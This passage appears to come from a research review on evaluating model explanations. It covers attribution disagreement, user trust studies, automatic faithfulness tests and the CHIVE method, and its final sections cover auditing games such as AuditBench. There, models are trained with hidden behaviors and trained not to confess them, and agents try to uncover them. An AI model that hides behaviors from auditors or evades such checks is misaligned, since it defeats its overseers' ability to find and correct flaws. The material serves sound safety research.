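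Prior beliefs also affect which explanation people choose when two conflict, which is common. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attributions. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

To measure disagreement, the researchers compared the *k* highest-scoring inputs in each explanation:

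feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-*k* lists) ÷ *k*

Rank agreement is stricter, because it counts only inputs that have the same position in both lists. If one method lists income, missed payments and age, and another lists missed payments, income and savings, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0.

The researchers compared six methods, and the results varied widely:

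- For a model that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.
- For a model that predicts a defendant's risk category, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.
- For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when they scored whole regions of the image. But two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

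The news result sounds worse than it is. If one method puts an extra word at the top of its list and every other word moves down a place, rank agreement falls to 0 even though the lists are nearly the same.

### Should the methods agree?

Some conflicts between explanations are not errors. Bove and colleagues note in their typology that LIME and SHAP should be expected to differ even when both are faithful. Dana's loan application, with an income of $35,000 and one missed payment, shows how this can happen.

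| Method | Income | Missed payment | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −10 | Missed payment |
| Gradient × input | 35 | −10 | Income |

The gradient and gradient × input rankings are both correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of one more unit: another $1,000 of income adds one point, and another missed payment subtracts 10. Gradient × input multiplies that effect by the amount Dana has, which gives the contribution of her whole income.

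Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account. On the defendant data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the change in the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

This justifies the methods but not the way people use them. All but one of the 25 interviewees knew that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. Yet they counted it as a disagreement when methods ranked the top inputs differently, and one complained that explanations "should agree on what are the most important features", although in Dana's case they shouldn't.

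When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to another 25 people, from universities and companies, hardly anyone chose between them by asking which question needed an answer. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. In another 32%, the reason was that one explanation matched intuition better, and in 23% it was that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. One person objected that it seemed unlikely for every input to push the prediction the same way, although this can happen. People who choose by intuition will tend to discard explanations that could have shown them something unexpected about the model.

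The paper also reports that 86% of responses described either arbitrary rules for resolving disagreements at work or no way of resolving them. That figure comes from only 14 people, two of whom said they would measure faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that their explanations agree, to an adjustable degree. In their typology, Bove and colleagues find this surprising, since people normally use explanations to learn about a model rather than change the model to suit the explanations. For Dana's lender, it could mean changing how the model treats income just to make two correct answers match, when it would be easier to state which question each method answers.

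### Trusting an explanation because it exists

Several of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed trusted the tools because they were popular. One said of SHAP that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

The follow-up survey tested this on 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw genuine charts, and the rest saw charts with the shuffled labels. Those who saw shuffled charts were less confident in the model, so they paid some attention to the content. But they were about as confident in the explanations as the other group, about as willing to deploy the model, and no more likely to voice suspicions. Across both groups, about two-thirds rated the model ready for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand them at all.

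Confidence in an explanation was therefore a poor indicator of its accuracy. The survey can't show how much trust the explanations added, because every participant received one. The typology by Bove and colleagues cites experiments in which explanations increased trust regardless of their quality. For language models, Lincroft and colleagues report that explanations made trust more appropriate in some studies and inflated it in others.

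People can also design explanations to mislead on purpose, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### Can people find a planted flaw?

The false ages were one of six problems that Kaur and colleagues set for the 11 data scientists. Participants noticed 2.5 of them on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Two of the problems raised this average. Ten people realized that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, which they could have known without any explanation, and eight recognized that 20 misclassified examples were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were faults in the data, such as three names for the same kind of federal job, and participants noticed these in only 11 of 44 opportunities (25%).

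*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger experiment with models that identify dog breeds. The researchers trained some of the models on pictures in which an irrelevant signal, such as a text tag, stripes or a blurred background, always accompanied one breed. They called a model flawed if adding the signal to other pictures made it choose that breed more than 85% of the time. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some of these people that such signals might be present.

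Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. SmoothGrad highlights pixels. TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a concept the user chose in advance, such as "text tag". The third method lists the training pictures that most influenced the output. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
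|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, and that even with one, only TCAV led people to reject a flawed model. That is fair if success means rejection. However, among people who were not warned, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed model a point lower than the normal one, while those who saw no explanation rated both the same. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate, which might be enough to prompt an auditor to investigate. None of the explanations raised the unwarned ratings, so there is also no sign here that they inflated trust.

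The readers missed the flaw partly because the explanations did not show it clearly. The researchers also compared attribution maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal. For dog pictures with a tag, SmoothGrad's similarity to the ideal was 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it didn't, so a reader could hardly tell the two models apart from their maps. With a blurred background, the similarity was only 0.30 even for a model that relied on the blur. These are failures of faithfulness, which better training for readers would not fix.

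Even a perfectly faithful method can miss this kind of flaw. If a picture has no tag, a faithful map of it can't highlight one, and TCAV gives no information about tags unless the user thinks to test for them. An auditor who concludes from such an accurate explanation that the model has no flaws repeats Marianne's mistake of treating an explanation of one case as a description of the whole model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more hopeful view, suggesting that some methods can reveal unknown signals, but it scores the explanations and doesn't test whether people notice anything.

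Explanations helped some participants in the survey by Kaur and colleagues. One asked what was happening with the "37/38 year olds", and another wondered whether a lender should favor married applicants. A third, with only two months of machine learning experience, worried that the model had learned about one group of people who would soon be older. Participants also read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less effort. Those who used the tools well investigated the data when they saw an odd result, while others treated the same charts as conclusive.

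## Which failure categories can be turned into automatic tests?

In the experiments with planted flaws, people missed most of the problems even when they had an explanation. An auditor may also have thousands of explanations to check, so it would help if software could reject the bad ones first. Software can test what an explanation implies about a model by changing something and measuring the result, but it can't determine what a reader will conclude.

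### A test for each category

| Category | Automatic test | What a failed test shows | What a passed test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | Change an input or activation and compare the effect with the one the explanation implies | The explanation is wrong about this change | Changes nobody tried |
| Distracted | Change whatever the explanation credits, alone and in groups | None of the changes tried affects the output | Whether it matters for the reason given |
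| Omission | Change things the explanation leaves out | The output depends on something unmentioned | Factors nobody thought to change |
| Unstable | Rerun the method with new random seeds | The explanation depends on chance | Whether the method is consistently wrong |
| Non-unique | Search for a rival that does as well on the same evidence | The evidence does not single out this explanation | Rivals outside the search |
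| Claim mismatch | Repeat the measurement where the claim is known to be false, such as on a null model | The measurement does not support the claim | Whether this was the right comparison for the claim |
| Misleading | Ask readers to predict the model's behavior with and without the explanation | These readers do worse with it | Other readers and other questions |

Tests for distraction are easy to automate because the factor to test is already in the explanation. If the explanation attributes the decision to Dana's postcode, software can change the postcode and rerun the loan model. Testing for omissions requires a search, since any input could be the one left out. The search is trivial for a model with three inputs, but for a prompt of several pages, a person or another model has to propose what to change.

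One procedure can test for both distracted explanations and omissions. For each concept in a question, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much changing the concept affects a model's answer with how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. If changing the postcode almost never alters the decision but 80% of explanations cite it, those explanations are distracted. If changing the missed payments usually alters the decision but only 5% of explanations mention them, the other 95% contain an omission.

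Instability is even easier to test, because the auditor only has to rerun the method and decide how much variation to accept, without needing to know the correct explanation.

Non-uniqueness is harder to test automatically, because failing to find a rival explanation doesn't prove that none exists. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME explanations across sets of models that perform almost equally well. It uses metamorphic tests, which check whether several results relate to each other as they should when the correct value of each is unknown. Its faithfulness test found violations in 6% of cases for models of house prices, and in 26% (SHAP) and 20% (LIME) for models of wine quality. But its test for diverging explanations applied to at most 12% of the pairs it considered, which left the rest untested.

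Claim mismatch is also only partly testable. Software can run the comparison with a null model, but it first has to know what the explanation claims, and a list of scores doesn't reveal this. For example, Shanklin and colleagues discuss a measure called infidelity:

infidelity = average over changes *I* of (φ·*I* − [f(x) − f(x − *I*)])²

Here φ is the list of attribution scores, and φ·*I* multiplies each one by the change in its input and adds the results. Suppose we lower Dana's income by $5,000, which lowers her score by 5 points. Her gradient explanation gives income an attribution score of 1, which implies a change of 1 × 5 = 5, so the error is zero. Her gradient × input explanation gives income 35, which implies a change of 175 and a squared error of 170² = 28,900. Both explanations are correct, but the formula treats the contributions in the gradient × input explanation as slopes. An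 automatic test that used infidelity on every attribution would therefore reject correct explanations.

A test for misleadingness needs a reader because an explanation misleads only if someone ends up with a false belief. A language model can stand in for the reader, as it did in the measurements of normalized simulatability gain. This makes the test automatic, but a model and a person may misread different things.

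### Models built to have a known answer

Before relying on these tests, researchers can try them on models whose workings they know. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each with one simple behavior. They compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one small piece of a program at a time.

One of their networks tests for distraction. It computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. With two classes and scores of 2 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 0.73. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change that probability. Some inputs add the same amount to every score, so they can't affect the output and should get no credit.

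Six of the seven methods tested made no error. The seventh, DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity with its activity on a baseline input, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalization step to the probabilities instead of the scores. When they corrected this, the error fell to zero. If the model's workings had been unknown, researchers could easily have blamed the method or the model.

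Another network tests whether a method gives credit to inputs that matter when their value is zero, such as a heart rate of zero. Gradient × input gives them no credit, because it multiplies the gradient by the input's value. Its error was 11.9, while the other methods had errors at or near zero.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. Deleting one word at a time assigned all the attribution to the trigger. Sampled Shapley values assigned it 67%, and integrated gradients only 4%. In a version of the model that responded to the trigger less reliably, no method assigned the trigger more than 8%. These low scores are hard to interpret because the correct attribution may be below 100% if the trigger doesn't fully determine the reply.

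The known answer must also describe the model rather than its data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticizes several earlier test suites on this point. If researchers generate labels from x₁, but x₂ is a copy of x₁ and the trained model uses x₂, a faithful attribution would credit x₂ and fail the test. Building the network by hand avoids this problem, but explanation methods that work on hand-built networks may not work on trained ones.

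Test suites for methods that read internals face the same trade-off. The tool Tracr converts readable programs into transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so researchers know the exact algorithm each network runs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on these networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones. As a compromise, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained transformers to follow a chosen circuit and prevented everything outside it from affecting the output. This produced more realistic networks with known circuits.

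*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known directions. As in real models, some specific directions can be active only when a more general one is. One SAE design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the activations better by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the directions themselves. An automatic test based on reconstruction would have given it a higher score for this.

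### Do faithfulness measures agree with one another?

For ordinary models, researchers have to rely on measures of faithfulness that need no known answer, and these agree only some of the time. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, found strong correlations between the rankings from five measures, but two others correlated with none of the rest.

Pooling different settings can also make agreement between measures look stronger than it is. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into a simple predictor and measures how well it reproduces the model's outputs. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with an established measure over all settings, but only 0.45 within a single dataset and model. The lower figure is more relevant to an auditor, who must choose a method for one particular model.

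For written explanations, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two pass-or-fail measures on common-sense questions. The measures disagreed in 48% of cases, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. The measures' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 when the SAEs were very different, but 0.08 when they differed in only one setting. Chanin trained each of these similar SAEs three times with different seeds, and for several measures a different SAE ranked first with each seed. The measures can therefore help reject a bad design but are little use for choosing between good ones.

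Two of the measures gave misleading scores, which is a worse problem than noise. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as a person's profession and gender. It then removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the confusion disappears. On artificial data, a perfect SAE built from the true directions scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The other, targeted probe perturbation, gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. The most reliable measure was a probing test that uses 113 datasets, compared with five in an older version.

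Even if all the measures agreed, they could share the same mistake. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore created cases in which they knew which explanation was faithful. They told one copy of a model that Berlin is the capital of France and another that London is. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good measure should score the explanation that mentions Berlin higher than the one that mentions London.

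None of the seven measures tested on four tasks with two models beat the random baseline of 0.50 every time. The most reliable one paraphrases a chain of thought and checks whether the answer stays the same. It scored significantly above 0.50 in five of eight tests.

Some measures scored almost zero, which looks much worse than guessing. But these measures give only a pass or a fail, and if both explanations get the same verdict, the formula counts it as a mistake. Ties probably account for most of these near-zero scores. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the pass-or-fail versions with graded ones, one measure rose from 0.008 to 0.824 on a fact-checking task. (On the other model, the graded version of the same measure scored only 0.28.)

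The edits did not always work either. An edited model should assign a higher probability to the explanation that matches its edit than to the other one. On a task about capitals and analogies, this happened less than half the time, so the supposedly correct answers for that task are doubtful. A low score there may be due to a failed edit rather than a poor measure.

### CHIVE

Most of these tests use planted causes or artificial models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, present a way to find and test causes of behavior that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

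1. **Sample.** The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, usually 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behavior, which stays the same from then on.
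3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways to find out what causes the behavior. After each edit, the target model answers again 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the yes-or-no question to each response.
4. **Verify.** A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

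In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down, and adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. This kind of error appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

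Removing the rest of the script left the error rate at 93%, so an explanation that cited the surrounding code as the cause would be distracted. Renaming only one parameter eliminated most of the errors, so the cause was the combination of the two names. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma still made the error 57% of the time. It seems to have relied on the names' meanings instead of following the arithmetic.

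Karvonen and colleagues use the results of individual edits as the correct answers, rather than the agent's explanations, because many of those are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each investigation provides up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the rest.

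The gap between 15 and 50 points exists because the measurements are noisy. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. A change of 50 points is very unlikely to be chance, but a real change of 25 points could be measured as 10. Another agent also repeated the edits, and the researchers kept the roughly 90% of claims that it could reproduce. They also removed claims with vague causes and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma.

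A complete investigation costs about $1–2. CHIVE can also expose a bad self-explanation without a planted hint. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's fame. The show was first on the list. After the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses, about as often as random choice would.

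### No uplift from reading activations

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test whether explanation tools help an AI agent predict a model's behavior. The agent saw a conversation and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also call one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, an NLA, or an SAE with labeled features. The table gives the AUC for claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

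| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's predictions, and the NLA and SAE made them significantly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Varying the number of tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

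The tools seem to describe the parts of a causal explanation without connecting them. An NLA description might mention both the parameter names and the wrong range, but not that one led to the other. An AI judge found a description that explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the agent could already see in the conversation.

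The tools changed the agent's answers. When an NLA changed Claude's verdict, it usually led Claude to conclude that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims, so the two changes roughly canceled out.

In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. The name was a default value in another tool's description, and changing it stopped the behavior. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. Given these descriptions, the agent lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. The descriptions were plausible and may have reflected something in the activations, but they led the agent to the wrong cause.

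The tools may have failed because the activations don't contain the causal link, in which case researchers would need to examine the model's weights or circuits. It's also possible that the activations contain the link but finding it requires better tools or better questions.

The agents could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues had to rule out changes because an agent that could edit the prompt or steer the model would be running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. This makes the test fair, but it excludes the most convincing use of these tools. Earlier NLA experiments, for example, tested descriptions by editing them and steering the model with the difference. Nobody knows the highest score possible from reading activations alone. The result is therefore good evidence against relying on these tools' output, but not against using them to design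 interventions.

An auditor with access to the model could also run the edit directly. Explanation tools matter most where no clean edit exists, such as when a model's good behavior may have depended on an unstated suspicion that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that if a tool fails on the easier questions, that is a bad sign for the harder ones. This seems reasonable, though the harder questions may concern internal states that show up more clearly in activations than the influence of a parameter name does.

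Supporters of these tools often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses rather than choosing between them. To test that use, Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviors from the original NLA paper to two older Claude models without giving the causes. The cause found with the NLA was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every behavior. This suggests the NLA was not needed to find these causes, although four cases is a small sample and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

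### Training models on the results

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to answer yes or no to tens of thousands of claims about their own behavior. Both models improved substantially on new claims, including claims from a different source of conversations, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation.

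The models also improved on planted hints, which were not part of the training. Before this training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes when asked whether removing a user's opinion from the prompt would change its answer. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of cases where it had not. The larger model improved less. It never answered yes before the training, and afterwards it did so in 11% of cases where the opinion had mattered.

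A Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. Both could have learned general patterns in how Qwen behaves, so Qwen had not necessarily learned to observe itself. Such predictions are still useful to an auditor, but the result gives no reason to prefer a model's own account to that of another model with the same training.

Models trained on full written explanations gave specific, confident explanations that were often wrong. These helped weaker models predict the target's behavior but made stronger models' predictions worse, because the stronger models already predicted well from the conversation alone. The same explanations would therefore pass a test for misleadingness when the reader is a weaker model and fail it when the reader is a stronger one. An auditor who uses a model as the reader should choose one about as capable as whoever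 will rely on the explanations.

### When the test is broken

A test based on edits can fail without anyone noticing. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe five ways this happened in their own work. They were checking safety benchmarks rather than explanations, but they used a similar method. They edited the test questions and checked whether a model's score changed when it should. The last column of the table applies each failure to tests of explanations.

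| Failure | What happened | Equivalent in a test of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The edit does nothing | New answer labels never reached the prompt that the scoring program used | Every input looks irrelevant, so correct explanations look distracted |
| The program can't read the answer | It recognized only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | A change of format counts as a change of answer |
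| The scoring is wrong | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype | The test reports the opposite of the truth |
| The statistics ignore pairing | The program sampled original and edited questions separately, which made the uncertainty unreliable | Real effects may look like noise |
| The result has two meanings | No change after an edit could indicate a fair model or a broken benchmark | No change confirms an explanation that calls an input irrelevant and contradicts one that credits it |

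Li and colleagues ran a check that missed the first failure. They confirmed that the edits changed the prompt in nearly every case, but they checked the output of one program, while another program with its own copy of the prompt did the scoring. In the scoring program, the edits had no effect on any question in two of the benchmarks.

Their repairs introduced another error. The new scoring program looked for two particular words among a model's 50 most likely next words. On most questions neither word was there, so the program chose the same answer every time and measured the effect of the edits as exactly zero. They noticed only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores. An auditor can guard against both problems by including an edit that must change the output, such as deleting the question, and checking that the test detects it.

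Li and colleagues propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could pass all six, because they had not fully implemented two of the checks, so this result doesn't measure how often audits fail in general. They also recommend publishing a record of every error found, because a corrected result otherwise looks the same as one that nobody checked.

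Many tests also depend on an AI judge, and Young's planted-hint results changed with the scorer. The phrase search alone found acknowledgments in 74.4% of cases, and adding the panel of models raised this to 82.6%, compared with Claude's 69.7%. For hints that cited a professor, Claude and the phrase search with the panel gave the same verdict 56.5% of the time. But one passed 53.9% of cases and the other 97.3%, so they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is

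(0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging the verdicts wouldn't fix this, because the scorers were applying different standards, so the auditor has to choose a standard first.

Karvonen and colleagues had similar trouble when they asked a judge to grade open-ended explanations. Explanations often named something close to the true cause, and longer ones could score better by including more guesses.

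Expert answers can also be an unreliable standard. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 work out what the parts of known circuits do, and used GPT-5 to compare its answers with published ones. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the published description might therefore have been right. Claude also showed signs of having memorized at least one published analysis, so a correct answer may not show that it can analyze a new circuit. Haklay and colleagues propose testing instead whether components with the same described function are interchangeable in the model, which requires no expert answer.

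### How many flagged explanations are bad?

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if bad explanations are rare. Suppose 5% of explanations are bad. A test has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of the bad ones, and 90% specificity, so it passes 90% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 explanations:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good | 95 | 855 | 950 |
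| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged explanations (about 32%) are bad, as are 5 of the 860 that pass (0.6%). If 30% of all explanations were bad, 79% of those flagged would be bad, so the same test can be far more useful on a poor explanation method than on a good one.

The share of explanations that fail is also a misleading estimate of how many are bad. Here the test flags 14%, almost three times the true rate. An auditor who knows the test's sensitivity and specificity can correct for this:

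true rate = (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%

Running more tests can produce more false alarms. If an auditor applied one test for each of the seven categories, each with 90% specificity and independent errors, 52% of good explanations would fail at least one. The auditor would do better to run a second test only on the explanations that the first one flagged. With the same accuracy and independent errors, the second test would flag about 40 of the 45 bad explanations and 10 of the 95 good ones, which would raise the share of flagged explanations that are bad to 81%. But tests that share an editing program or an AI judge will tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if an edit never reaches the model, a good explanation would fail both tests.

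## Do explanation tools help automated auditors find hidden behavior?

Researchers also use auditing games to measure directly how useful explanations are in an audit, because an explanation can pass every automatic test without helping the auditor, or help despite being flawed. They plant a behavior in a model, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behavior is, and measure the tool's uplift, which is how much more often the auditor finds the behavior with the tool than without it.

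### AuditBench

*AuditBench* compares 12 tools on 56 models, while earlier games had only a handful. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to act as a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 behaviors. Some of these show up in ordinary conversation, such as flattering the user or becoming increasingly peppy. Others appear only in certain circumstances. One model subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

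The researchers taught each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had displayed the behavior.

Many of these models admitted to the behavior when asked, which a competent deceiver wouldn't do, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. One version used only good examples, which were conversations with the confession edited out. A stricter version, called KTO, also used the original confessions as bad examples. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the model not to confess gives 56 models.

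The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target, and in most settings it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them matches the planted behavior. The auditor makes 16 attempts on each target with each tool, for a total of 896 per tool.

With ten guesses, the agent could name some hidden behaviors without finding evidence of them, since flattery and deference are flaws an auditor might list for any chatbot. But it gets ten guesses with every tool, so the comparison between tools is still fair.

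| Tool, in addition to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts from the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without examining the model's internals. Text completion drops the chat format and has the target continue plain text. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling sets the first words of its reply. A model that has learned to hide something when answering as an assistant may reveal it in these other situations. The tools helped only when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results.

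Petri is an automated tester that puts a model through prepared scenarios. Honesty steering is meant to make the target more honest by adding a direction to its activations, but it did more harm than any other tool.

### Results depend on how the target learned

Five of the tools use model internals: honesty steering, a second kind of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and an activation oracle. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

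| Source of the behavior | Training against confession | Average effect of the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Good examples only | Less than one point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

Nothing worked well on the hardest targets (last row). Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

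Text completion did best on models trained on documents, with success rates of 86.6% and 82.6%. This is partly because a model trained on 40,000 reports about PRISM-4 will tend to write another one when given plain text to continue. An auditor of a commercial model can't count on this, because usually nobody has written documents describing its hidden flaws.

The researchers don't know which kind of target most resembles a future model with real hidden behavior, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds. A developer who had tested a tool only on the kind in the table's first row would have concluded that reading internals helps.

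### From 1 to 8 of 16

SAEs helped the agent little on average, but they helped a lot with one model, which had learned from documents to be skeptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this skepticism in 1 of 16 attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it had an SAE.

A jump this large has a probability of less than 1% if the tool has no effect, but with 672 combinations of tool and target, up to five such jumps could occur by chance. The agent's behavior is better evidence than the count. The SAE showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask the target about AI policy until the bias became clear. Other tools also helped. The activation oracle raised the count to 14, and two of the tools that don't use internals raised it to 15.

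No tool that used internals helped the agent with the model that treats Anthropic researchers differently. The agent found this behavior through user sampling, which has the target write messages as a user. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on the other. The target invented users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the target treated people from different companies.

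The design of the tools may explain that failure. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle always gave results for the same 50 general prompts, and the agent could not choose other text. If none of those prompts came from an Anthropic researcher, the activations may have contained no trace of the behavior. The results are therefore weaker evidence of what an auditor could do with an SAE that it can run on any conversation.

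### Why good tools fail in an agent's hands

To develop the tools, the researchers also tested them without an agent. In one test, they gave a tool's output to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked for ten guesses at the hidden behavior. In another, they told a model the true behavior and asked whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on these tests often did not help the agent. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and offers three explanations.

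First, agents underuse their tools. When text completion was available without the second model, the agent didn't try it at all in two-thirds of attempts. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have used anyway. The categories for failed explanations don't cover this problem, because the agent never obtained the useful output.

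Noisy output also distracts agents from searches that would have worked. Under honesty steering, targets often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. On targets trained with documents and good examples only, honesty steering lowered success by 11 points.

Petri's transcripts caused similar trouble without having to be false. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat, and half of them used those questions to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. Petri raised detection of a model that defers to users from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts, but lowered detection of one that cares strongly about animal welfare from 60 to 37. An accurate account of one problem can leave an auditor less likely to find another. (Here the agent gets distracted, which is different from a distracted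 explanation.)

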